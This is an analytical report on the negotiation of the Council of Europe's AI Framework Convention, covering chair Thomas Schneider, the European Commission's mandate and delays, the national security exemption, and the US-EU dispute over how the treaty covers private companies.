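# Thomas Schneider, the European Commission and the United States in the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI treaty

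## Who negotiated the treaty, and what could the chair decide?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it agree to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI systems. A committee of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, negotiated the text between 2022 and 2024. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, chaired the committee.

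The European Commission, which negotiated for the European Union, and the United States dominated the talks, according to Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Neither the EU nor the United States is a member of the Council of Europe, and neither had a vote. They disagreed about the treaty's scope, and critics later accused Schneider of leaning towards the Americans.

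### Three institutions with similar names

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is not part of the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe have joined several of its other treaties, including the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Its governing body, the Committee of Ministers, is made up of the member states' foreign ministers, whose deputies do much of the work. The Committee creates specialist committees, tells them what to produce and adopts the result.

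The Council of the EU, where the governments of the EU's 27 member states meet in Brussels, authorises the European Commission, the EU's executive, to negotiate treaties. The Commission asked for authority to negotiate the AI treaty in August 2022, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), and got it in November. All 27 states are also members of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, so the governments that instructed the Commission had their own seats there.

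### What the ministers ordered

Preparation for the treaty began in September 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI produced a feasibility study in December 2020, consulted the public in the spring of 2021, and delivered a list of possible elements on 3 December 2021. According to the European Commission's summary, the list proposed sorting AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk, banning the last group, and giving people a right to know when they were dealing with a machine and to choose a human instead. Hoxtell notes that respondents to the consultation were divided over whether to regulate the private sector directly. This disagreement continued after CAHAI ended.

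The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022. Its first instructions called for an "appropriate legal instrument" by 15 November 2023 and allowed, but did not require, the wider framework to include a binding one. At its first plenary, in April 2022, the committee unanimously recommended a binding instrument that interested non-member states could join (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2022).

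On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers agreed and told the CAI to "proceed speedily with the elaboration of a legally binding instrument", either a convention or a framework convention. The instrument was to focus on general common principles, be conducive to innovation and be open to non-member states. It was also to take account of other international legal frameworks, including "those under development", which probably meant the EU's AI Act, then being negotiated in Brussels. The text could be read as supporting both later protagonists, though the ministers did not spell this out. The Americans could cite the general principles and the openness to non-member states, and the Commission could cite the reference to unfinished law.

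### Who could vote, speak and propose text

The Commission had no vote of its own. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), which sets out the CAI's terms of reference, gives each member state one vote. It lists the EU among the participants that may send representatives "without the right to vote", along with the United States, Canada, the Holy See, Japan and Mexico. New terms for 2024 and 2025 moved the treaty's deadline to 30 April 2024 but did not change the voting rights.

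The Commission and the United States were formally equal, but the Commission had 27 of the 46 voting governments behind it. That was a majority, though four votes short of two-thirds. At the second plenary, in September 2022, the EU delegation explained that neither the Commission nor any EU state could take an official position until the Council of the EU had decided on a mandate, which suggests that the EU expected its members to coordinate closely.

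A majority in the CAI had limited power over the treaty's substance. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which sets the general rules for such committees, allows an ad hoc committee like the CAI to take decisions by vote only on procedure. On substance, the committee has to reach a unanimous recommendation. If that proves impossible, it may make a majority recommendation, but it must then set out the dissenting opinions. A simple majority also could not reclassify a dispute over substance as procedural, because that takes two-thirds of the votes cast.

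A delegation without a vote could still speak and propose text, but under the Council of Europe's rules, its proposal could go to a vote only if a member state sponsored it. The Commission had 27 potential sponsors in the EU's member states. The United States could probably have found one without much difficulty, since the United Kingdom, a Council of Europe member, took its side on the question of private companies. The United States had greater leverage from being able to refuse to sign, because the ministers wanted a treaty that countries beyond Europe would join.

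Other non-member states joined as the talks went on. Schneider's lecture slides, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), list eleven in all, seven of them in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay) and four elsewhere (Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See). Russia ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022, before the first plenary.

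The observers that represented no state included campaign groups such as Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Human Rights Watch, as well as the International Chamber of Commerce, technology companies and academic bodies. Schneider counts more than 70 such representatives and stresses that they could comment and propose text until the last day. They did so in the plenary. In September 2022 the committee assigned the preparation of the text to a Drafting Group of potential parties to the treaty, which included the Commission and the United States but excluded these observers.

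### Thomas Schneider

Schneider had worked in internet diplomacy for two decades before becoming chair, and had already brokered one deal among governments in which the United States had a particular stake. He is an ambassador at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, where he has headed international affairs, and he has coordinated Switzerland's follow-up to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society since 2003. According to the OECD's speaker biography, *Thomas Schneider*, he chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, from 2014 to 2017. There he negotiated the compromise among governments over the "IANA stewardship transition", in which the US government gave up its oversight of the internet's central registries of names and addresses.

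He was also a vice-chair of the OECD's digital policy committee. Within the Council of Europe, he chaired the committee on media and the information society in 2018 and 2019, and he sat on CAHAI's bureau throughout its existence. Switzerland belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, which must have made him an easier choice for a committee that hoped to attract non-European countries. However, the published decisions don't include reasons for his election.

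The CAI elected Schneider chair in April 2022 for one year, renewable once. The agenda of the fifth plenary, in April 2023, included the election of a chair, and he stayed in post. His second term should have ended in April 2024, but he continued until September, apparently because the committee held no plenary between March and September at which to elect a successor. The text was finished by then. In September the committee elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, until the end of 2025. A new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has since replaced the CAI, and Schneider is also its vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026).

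### What the chair could do

Schneider could decide nothing of substance by himself. Under the Council of Europe's rules, the chair conducts the meeting. He may sum up the conclusions whenever he thinks it necessary, call to order a speaker who strays from the subject, and settle doubts about the order of voting on rival proposals. The Secretary General draws up the draft agenda in close consultation with him, but the committee adopts it. The chair normally keeps his right to speak and vote as the member for his own country. However, the Council of Europe pays for a second delegate from his state so that someone else can put the national case, and Switzerland sent a foreign ministry lawyer to the first plenary.

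These are ordinary powers. The right to sum up may matter more than it seems in a body that works by consensus, because somebody has to say when consensus exists.

At its first plenary, the committee gave Schneider a more important task, which was to prepare a draft text before the next plenary. He wrote this "zero draft" with the Secretariat, the Council of Europe's permanent staff. It followed most of CAHAI's ideas and covered both public and private users of AI, but left out national defence. Schneider continued to draft provisions afterwards. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) combines provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed with others, marked as such, that the chair had drafted with the Secretariat. Delegations could reject his wording, but they were negotiating from a draft he had structured,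 which gave him considerable influence.

Schneider could also steer the negotiations through the Bureau, which consisted of the chair, the vice-chair and seven other members. It prepared the plenaries, and in May 2023 Schneider convened it to work out the next steps on the treaty. The rules forbid a bureau to decide substantive issues on the committee's behalf or to act as a drafting committee, beyond occasional limited tasks. Only member states can sit on a bureau, so the United States had no seat. In April 2022 seven of the nine seats went to people from EU countries (Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Italy, Slovenia and Spain), and the other two to people from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A Turkish member replaced the French one that September. The United States also had no vote in electing the chair, while EU governments had enough votes to decide that election on a second ballot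 if they voted together.

### The course of the talks

The dates below come from the Council of Europe's web page *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, Schneider's slides, and a chronology by the online observatory Digital Watch, *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–6 April 2022 | First plenary, in Rome: the CAI elects Schneider and asks him for a draft |
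| 30 June 2022 | The Committee of Ministers orders a binding treaty; Schneider circulates the zero draft |
| 21–23 September 2022 | Second plenary: preliminary reading; the CAI sets up the Drafting Group |
| November 2022 | The Council of the EU gives the Commission its mandate |
| 11–13 January 2023 | Third plenary |
| 1–3 February 2023 | Fourth plenary; the revised zero draft becomes public that month |
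| 19–21 April 2023 | Fifth plenary |
| 31 May–2 June 2023 | Sixth plenary |
| July 2023 | The CAI's consolidated working draft appears |
| 24–26 October 2023 | Seventh plenary |
| 5–8 December 2023 | Eighth plenary: the CAI decides to publish the outcome of the second reading |
| 23–26 January 2024 | Ninth plenary |
| 11–14 March 2024 | Tenth plenary: the CAI settles the final text |
| 16 April 2024 | The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposes amendments |
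| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty |
| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius; the United States and the EU sign the same day |

Substantive negotiations took up only part of this period. A plenary was originally scheduled for 23–25 November 2022, but the committee moved its next meeting to January 2023, by which time the Commission had its mandate. Schneider dates the start of negotiations to 1 January 2023, while Hoxtell says they did not begin in earnest until that spring. On either account, the delegations settled the contested articles in little more than a year. They missed their first deadline by four months.

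### What the evidence is worth

Three kinds of record exist, and each is incomplete. The official minutes are reliable on dates, decisions and procedure, but they rarely attribute a position to a country. For example, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the second plenary notes that some delegations wanted to focus mainly on public authorities, but does not name them. Hoxtell ascribes that position to the United States. The Secretariat, which wrote the minutes, also helped the chair write his drafts. The papers of the Drafting Group, where most of the bargaining took place, were confidential.

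Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, filled part of the gap by reporting on the closed talks from leaked texts. Its reports are specific and were written during the talks, but people who leak usually want something, and a leaked draft shows only one version of a text that kept changing.

The third source is Hoxtell's study, which the Global Public Policy Institute published in November 2025 for ENSURED, a research project on the EU and global governance. It draws on official documents, press reports and seven anonymous online interviews held in July and August 2025, more than a year after the committee finished the text. Hoxtell interviewed two members of the CAI Bureau, one Commission representative, one government participant in the negotiations, one AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector.

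Hoxtell's study has weaknesses as evidence on whether Schneider was neutral. Its list of interviews identifies nobody as American, and some of what it reports about American motives comes from the Commission's representative, who was on the opposing side in the negotiations. Schneider was on the Bureau in July 2025, so he may be one of the two Bureau members on the list. The study also cites Euractiv on several of the disputed points, and on those points the two should not count as independent sources.

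## What did the EU's 2022 decision allow the Commission to do, and why was national security left out?

On 21 November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the treaty on the Union's behalf, but only on matters of exclusive competence, where only the EU may make binding commitments. The governments kept their own seats in the CAI and remained responsible for national security. The finished treaty exempts national security, although American officials reportedly wanted it covered.

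### What the Council authorised

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) has three articles and twelve recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Its legal basis is Articles 114 and 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 218 sets the procedure for international agreements, in which the Commission recommends negotiations and the Council authorises them. The Council may also give the negotiator directives and name a committee to consult. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market. It is also the main legal basis of the AI Act, so for legal purposes the governments were treating a human rights treaty largely as market regulation.

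They then had to show that the treaty touched the EU's exclusive competence. Only the EU may conclude an international agreement to the extent that doing so could "affect common rules or alter their scope". According to the case law that the European Commission cited in its August recommendation, this can happen where EU law, either in force or foreseeable, covers much of the same subject matter.

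The governments pointed to existing EU rules on product safety, online services, data protection and equal treatment. But much of their case depended on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and the EU had not yet passed. Like the zero draft, the proposal set rules for the design, development and use of AI by both public and private bodies, so a treaty on the same subject could change what the EU's rules covered.

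Article 1 contains the limit to exclusive competence, which the Commission had not asked for. The Commission objected in a statement of 16 November, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). It called both the limit and the reference to Article 114 "legally incorrect". It argued that nobody could know the right legal basis until the content of the agreement was known, and that the talks might well raise matters in other areas of EU competence. However, it added that, judging by the zero draft, the entire treaty might fall within exclusive competence anyway. It promised to negotiate on those principles and reserved its rights. The Commission and the governments therefore began the talks with different views of how much Article 1's limit covered.

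The Commission's view largely prevailed. In June 2024, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) called for the EU to sign alone, without its member states. The governments' draft decision on ratification, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), accepted that only the EU should become a party, but set conditions. The EU should seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. If it failed to get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

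### What the member states still had to do

All 27 member governments could still attend the negotiations, speak and vote, but on matters of exclusive EU competence they were expected to back the Commission's position. Under Recital 11, they were asked to support the Union negotiator "in full mutual respect", in line with the principle of sincere cooperation, which requires the EU and its members to help each other carry out their treaty tasks. Hoxtell reports that the Commission managed this coordination tightly and invoked sincere cooperation to keep the governments together, though the source is a civil society representative.

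Article 2 also required the Commission to consult the Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of national officials, and to report to it regularly. The Council could demand written reports as well. Drafts of the negotiating directives from October 2022 went further, requiring a meeting of these officials before every negotiating session and a report after it. The Commission was thus supervised fairly closely by governments that were also present at the negotiations.

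### From the August draft to the final text

The Czech government, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, collected written comments on the Commission's recommendation in September. On 7 October it circulated two alternatives, Option A and Option B, in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Both added Article 114 and the limit to exclusive competence, but they differed on national security.

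Under Option A, the decision would state that national security remained the sole responsibility of each member state, but the treaty could still cover it, as the zero draft did. Option B would drop that statement and require the Union to make the treaty consistent with the AI Act, "including as regards the scope". The presidency explained that this meant keeping national security out of the treaty, because the AI Act excluded it.

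| | Commission, August | Option A | Option B | Adopted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters the Commission may negotiate | Whole treaty | Exclusive competence only | Exclusive competence only | Exclusive competence only |
| Reference to Article 114 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National security is each state's sole responsibility | Not mentioned | Stated | Not mentioned | Stated |
| Cooperation with member states | Not mentioned | Close cooperation where competence is partly national | General duty to support the Commission | As in Option A |
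| Point 12 of the directives | Treaty "fully compatible" with the AI Act's provisions | "Fully consistent" with its objectives and provisions | As in Option A, "including as regards the scope" | In a separate addendum |

The recitals and articles of the final decision follow Option A. Recital 10 contains Option A's sentence on national security, and the last paragraph of Article 2 repeats Option A's wording on matters that fall partly within national competence.

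The published decision does not reproduce the directives, so it does not show which version of point 12 the governments adopted. Only Option B's version clearly required the Commission to get national security out of the treaty. The Council of the European Union recorded that the working party agreed on a further compromise on 27 October. That compromise could have combined Option A's recitals with Option B's point 12.

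The difference may have mattered less over time. Under every version of point 12, the Union had to take account of "future developments in the legislative process". Once the EU's legislators had exempted national security from the AI Act, the Commission could argue for the same exemption in the treaty under either option.

### What the directives asked for

The directives in the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) changed little in the October drafts. They list what the Union "should aim to achieve", so they were goals rather than conditions for signing.

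Under point 14, the Commission was to seek clear and proportionate rules "applicable to public and private entities across the AI value chain", scaled to risk. This gave it a written reason to resist the American proposal to leave private companies out by default. Under other points, it was to seek the EU's right to join the treaty, freedom for parties to protect people more strongly than the treaty required, and room for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under official supervision. The Commission also wanted a disconnection clause, already provided for in the zero draft, which would let EU states go on applying EU law among themselves on matters the treaty covered.

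The directives called for open, inclusive and transparent negotiations. Civil society, business, academia and standards bodies were to have "meaningful participation", and the inputs of all negotiating parties were to count equally. These goals were hard to reconcile with the closed Drafting Group, which the Commission eventually accepted.

The drafts did not rank the goals, one of which was to strengthen cooperation with non-European countries that might join. If such a country refused to accept rules for private companies, the Commission would have to choose between those rules and the country's participation, and it could cite the directives to justify either choice.

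### Why the Commission slowed the talks

The Commission began holding back the negotiations before it had a mandate. In August 2022 it wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) reports that the Commission unexpectedly asked at the September plenary for more time to align the zero draft with the AI Act.

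The claim of exclusive competence made this tactic effective. If the EU had exclusive competence over the treaty, the member states should not negotiate it individually, and the Commission could not negotiate it until the Council of the EU gave permission. That left most of the CAI's voting members without a position. In the meantime, the Commission suggested discussing less controversial parts of the text.

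Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks. This claim is fairly reliable because one of the two interviewees cited for it is the Commission's own representative, who had no obvious reason to invent it. The delay also caused friction with other delegations and with the CAI.

The Commission wanted the AI Act settled first, partly to protect it. Parliament and Council were still arguing over the Act, and a treaty with different definitions or obligations could have forced them to change it or kept the EU from joining the treaty. In August, the Commission told the governments that the negotiations must not undermine the "consistency and uniformity" of EU rules on AI, and that the final AI Act should be preserved among EU states.

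It also wanted to build the EU's approach into the first binding treaty on AI, which was difficult while the EU was still deciding what that approach was. A settled Act would also let EU states meet their treaty obligations simply by complying with it. According to Hoxtell, this expectation guided the Europeans' whole negotiating position.

Critics thought delaying the treaty would do too much harm. Global Partners Digital pointed out that Council of Europe members outside the EU would mostly not get the AI Act's protection and would have to wait longer for any binding rules. It also considered the Act too weak on human rights to substitute for the treaty. Gregor Strojin, the CAI's vice-chair, warned that without binding rules "unacceptable patterns and practices will entrench themselves further".

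The measurable delay was modest. The Council took three months to grant the mandate, and one plenary slipped by about two months. The Commission wanted the AI Act adopted before the treaty, but formally the order was reversed. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and the EU adopted the Act a month later. The Commission did gain time for the legislation to advance far enough to be a usable guide in the talks, which mattered most on national security.

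### How national security left the treaty

The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, and the treaty's zero draft excluded it. The dispute concerned other security work, such as the use of AI by intelligence services.

At first the EU had no settled position on national security. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to them alone. In October 2022 the Czech presidency wrote as if the Act already contained the wider exemption, although negotiations were still under way. The final Act contains it. Hoxtell reports that the unfinished debate left the Commission unsure of its mandate in the CAI and that its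 outcome resolved the uncertainty.

The same study reports that the Council never gave the Commission a mandate to include national security in the treaty. Its only source is the interview with the Commission's representative, but the published decision supports the claim. The decision allowed the Commission to act for the Union only on matters of exclusive competence, and recital 10 assigned national security to the member states.

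The Commission's lack of a mandate only partly explains the exemption. Without one, it could not accept treaty rules on national security on the EU's behalf, but the 27 governments had their own seats and could have negotiated such rules themselves, as Option A apparently allowed. They had just fought to keep the subject out of the AI Act, so they probably did not want it in the treaty either. Hoxtell also says the Commission insisted that the treaty follow the Act's exemption, which goes further than lacking authority to discuss the matter. Most likely, the governments wanted national security left out and the Commission argued for this on their behalf.

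There is less evidence about the United States. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security for two reasons. The first was to keep out governments that disregard human rights, such as China's. Any state may apply to join the treaty, but such a government would be unlikely to accept limits on its security services. Hoxtell's only source for this reason is the civil society representative. The second was that states which respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds if the treaty was to set a global standard. Hoxtell attributes this to the same person and to a government participant whose country the study does not name.

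According to Hoxtell, the United States gave way when it accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position. The study cites no interview for this, only the treaty, whose text shows the outcome but not who conceded. The Euractiv reports relayed by Statewatch do not settle the point, because they cover the Commission's letter and an American request for closed drafting. The EU's own papers confirm that national security was an open question among European governments in October 2022, but they do not record the American position.

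The part of this account about the United States is therefore based on two interviews. It is not an established fact, but it is plausible, since the Biden administration reportedly saw the treaty as a way to build agreement on responsible government use of AI.

### What Article 3 exempts

Article 3 exempts AI activities related to the protection of national security interests. The exemption comes with the understanding that states carry out these activities in line with "applicable international law", including their human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions and processes.

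The European Commission summarised this in 2024 as something states "must" do. The treaty's wording is softer and refers to obligations that states already have under international law, so it probably adds little. The exemption removes the treaty's specific safeguards from this field, including notice that a person is dealing with a machine, access to remedies, and assessments of a system's risks and effects.

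Civil society groups, including AlgorithmWatch, warned that governments could use national security as a broad excuse for AI that violates people's rights. Hoxtell largely agrees, writing that the exemption excludes some of the most rights-sensitive uses of AI and makes outside scrutiny of them harder. The study also credits civil society with winning the language on international law. That claim rests on the interview with the civil society representative, who had an interest in making it.

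EU states face a further limit that non-EU parties do not. Recital 10 of the 2022 decision lets member states define their essential security interests when they implement the treaty, but it does not let them use those interests to escape EU law.

The governments continued to restrict the Commission on national security after the negotiations. In their 2025 draft decision on ratification, they told it to refrain from "discussing or taking any position" on national security uses of AI in the Conference of the Parties.

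## What did the United States want, and how was the dispute over private companies settled?

The United States wanted the treaty to bind governments in their own use of AI and to leave private companies out unless a country chose to include them. The Commission wanted companies covered by default. The text negotiators agreed in March 2024 is closer to the American position, since each party decides whether to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to its companies. But every party must address the risks that companies create and declare how it has chosen to do so.

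### Why the Americans resisted rules for companies

According to Hoxtell, American negotiators made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI. They made one exception, for companies acting on behalf of public agencies, because Congress had already authorised the executive to set terms for its contractors.

The administration had much less authority over other companies. Congress was still debating AI and had passed no general law on it, so President Biden's officials had to work within existing statutes. Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, applied largely to federal agencies. If the American negotiators had agreed to regulate private companies, they would have been promising legislation that only Congress could pass. They also had no domestic framework on which to base detailed positions, whereas the Commission had the draft AI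 Act, and they preferred general principles.

The administration did want a treaty. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, it hoped that like-minded democracies would agree on what a democratic state should and should not do with AI, and it thought such an agreement would be useful in its rivalry with China. Rules for governments were enough for this. The evidence for these aims is second-hand, while the legal obstacle is better established because the lack of a federal AI law and the reach of the executive order are on the public record.

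### Leverage without a vote

European governments wanted American support because the United States is home to the leading AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. They also feared that letting Washington exempt those companies, its condition for signing, would fundamentally weaken the treaty.

Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel sided with the United States, and Japan had joined them by early 2024. The United Kingdom was probably the most useful ally, because it had a vote and could block unanimity in the CAI.

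Money may also have played a part. Euractiv reported, citing one anonymous source, that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it did for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The source suggested this was one reason the Secretariat had been lenient towards the American proposal. The motive is plausible, since Hoxtell mentions budget constraints that Russia's expulsion made worse. But the Secretariat also wanted as many countries as possible to join, which alone would explain its leniency.

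### Opt-in against opt-out

The United States presented its opt-in proposal at the sixth plenary, which ended on 2 June 2023. Under the wording Euractiv published, the treaty would cover AI designed, developed or used by a state or by someone acting on its behalf. A party could declare, on joining or later, how far the treaty would apply beyond that. A party that made no declaration would have no obligations regarding companies that were not acting for a state.

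Under the Commission's opt-out model, the treaty would cover companies unless a party exempted them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's version allowed exemptions only from certain obligations and for a limited time.

Under either model, a government could have kept its companies out of the treaty, at least for a while. According to Hoxtell and Euractiv, the difference was embarrassment, because an opt-out would have required Washington to announce that it was exempting American companies from a human rights treaty, while an opt-in would have let it stay silent. The opt-out would also have had a time limit, after which the United States would have had to apply the treaty to its companies, whether or not Congress had passed a law.

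The Commission's best argument was that AI can harm people's rights regardless of who uses it. Someone whom an algorithm unfairly refuses a job or a loan is harmed just as much when the employer or bank is private. Civil society groups went further, arguing that most of the risks come from the private sector. The Commission also argued that a blanket exemption would conflict with international law, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. It presumably meant states' existing duty, under the European Convention on Human Rights for example, to protect people from abuses by private parties.

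Supporters of the opt-in model answered that strict rules would help nobody in countries that refused to sign. Hoxtell reports that negotiators saw the model as a way to attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies. People in the EU would have the AI Act in any case. But if a country signs only because it can leave companies out, the treaty doesn't protect people there from companies either. That mattered most for Council of Europe members outside the EU, which would not have the AI Act.

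Much therefore depended on whether those countries would have accepted an opt-out treaty without the Americans. The United Kingdom reportedly would not have, and there is little evidence about the others.

### From the October letter to the March settlement

On 23 October 2023, the day before the seventh plenary, seven members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging the American delegation to support a treaty covering both the public and the private sector (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2023). In support, they quoted the White House, which in July had called the AI companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and had said that reducing the risks of AI would require new laws.

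This was a fair point about consistency, but the obstacle remained, since the administration's support for new laws didn't mean they were in place. The signatories also had little formal power over the outcome, because the House does not vote on ratifying treaties.

The dispute reached a crisis at the ninth plenary, on 23–26 January 2024. The talks stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The note is not fully reliable, since it is dated two weeks before the meeting it describes and treats the United Kingdom as an observer. However, other accounts agree on the substance of the dispute and on most of the coalition's members.

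On the second day of that meeting, three technology trade associations gave Blinken the opposite advice. The Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote to him opposing binding standards for private industry. In the letter, which SIIA (2024) published, they objected to giving regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" while Congress was considering hundreds of AI bills and state legislatures were considering more than 170. They warned that new obligations might conflict with the companies' voluntary commitments, which included outside testing of new systems and labels for AI-generated content.

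They also expected European governments to discriminate against American companies. Their example was the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law under which the Commission had designated six "gatekeeper" companies, five of them American and none European.

Parts of this letter were wrong or exaggerated. The Digital Markets Act is EU law, and the Council of Europe had nothing to do with it. The treaty also would not have let the Council of Europe regulate American companies, because the United States would first have had to ratify it and would then have written its own rules. The associations had a stronger argument about timing, since a treaty commitment would have narrowed Congress's choices before Congress had made any. Neither letter seems to have changed the American position, which was the same before and after both.

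The final plenary opened on 11 March with the dispute over private companies still unsettled. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty as close to collapse. By 14 March the delegations had agreed on a text, and the Commission had given up its demand that the treaty cover companies by default.

No published source describes the last round of bargaining in detail, but the Commission would have had good reason to give way. The National Law Review names eight EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, that preferred more signatories to a more ambitious text. Hoxtell repeats the list, citing the same article among others. If the list is right, those governments were not prepared to lose the Americans over this issue.

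The EU also had less to lose by conceding. On 13 March, during the plenary, the European Parliament approved the AI Act, so the EU's own rules for companies no longer depended on the treaty. The Commission's representative told Hoxtell that European negotiators accepted a more flexible text to get a more global treaty.

### What Article 3(1) requires

Article 3(1) of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, has two subparagraphs. Subparagraph (a) requires every party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The treaty therefore still applies when a ministry hires a company to run its benefits software.

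Subparagraph (b) deals with all other private activity, and begins with a duty. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from such activity in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, which is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party can do this in either of two ways:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain nearly all of the treaty's substance, including its principles on transparency, equality and privacy, its rules on remedies, and its requirements for assessing risks.
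- It can take "other appropriate measures" to fulfil the duty. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate".

Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty. It may amend the declaration at any time, and nothing in the article prevents it from switching from full application to the looser alternative.

The subparagraph ends with a safeguard that a party carrying out the duty may not limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This partly answers the Commission's objection about international law, but it creates no new protection, even where a state's existing obligations are weak.

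Under Article 24, each party must also report on what it has done under both subparagraphs, within two years of joining and periodically after that. A government that chooses "other appropriate measures" must therefore describe them to the other parties, which can discuss the report and make recommendations but can't impose a penalty.

The Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, gives governments wide latitude in how they implement it. They may rely on existing laws, and their measures may include guidance, other non-binding steps and industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation. But the report also describes the treaty's aim as compliance by both public and private actors, so a party that did nothing at all would be in breach. The report is meant to help readers understand the treaty and is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

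| | US proposal, 2023 | EU opt-out proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and their contractors | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Other companies, if the state makes no choice | Not covered | Covered | The state must make a choice |
| What the state may choose | To extend the treaty to companies | To exempt companies from certain obligations for a time | Full application or other appropriate measures |
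| Minimum duty towards private-sector risks | None | The obligations without an exemption | To address the risks and report on how |

### Two parties, two choices

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, shows that Norway and Ukraine have made opposite choices about private actors. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to them. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures instead. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so neither declaration has legal effect under it yet.

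Suppose both countries ratify, and a private bank in each uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Norway will need rules under which the bank or a regulator assesses and documents the system's risks to human rights. If the system could significantly affect those rights, applicants should be able to get enough information to contest a refusal and to complain to an authority. Norway must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It may already have laws that do some of this, and it can adjust the requirements to the level of risk.

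Ukraine will have to address the same risks, such as discrimination against some group of borrowers, but it can choose its own means. It might enforce its existing laws on discrimination and data protection, issue guidance to banks, or pass a law as strict as Norway's. The treaty won't require Ukraine to give the bank's customers the specific information or complaint procedure described above.

If the bank were instead running a loan scheme on behalf of the government, subparagraph (a) would apply and the two countries would have the same obligations.

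Ukraine's declaration also shows how little information the duty to declare may produce. It repeats the treaty's phrase about other appropriate measures without naming any. The EU, by contrast, declared that it will use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to companies that sell or use AI in the Union. The United States and the United Kingdom have made no declaration, and they don't have to until they ratify.

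### Did the opt-in model prevail?

Hoxtell concludes that the United States got what it wanted, and that this reflected significant American influence. That is correct on the main point, because the treaty's detailed obligations cover companies only if a government chooses to apply them, as the United States had proposed in June 2023.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, took a similar view. In April 2024 it unanimously welcomed the draft but called the separate treatment of the private sector a "significant loophole". It urged every member state to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen the rules over time. The amendments it listed concerned other subjects, which suggests that the Assembly regarded this compromise as closed.

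The final treaty still requires governments to address private-sector risks, declare how they will do so and report on the results, whereas the American proposal would have let them ratify it and ignore the private sector altogether. Hoxtell credits the Commission with winning the requirement to declare and with preventing the complete exclusion of companies. The study cites only the treaty for the first claim, but both fit what the Commission had been asking for.

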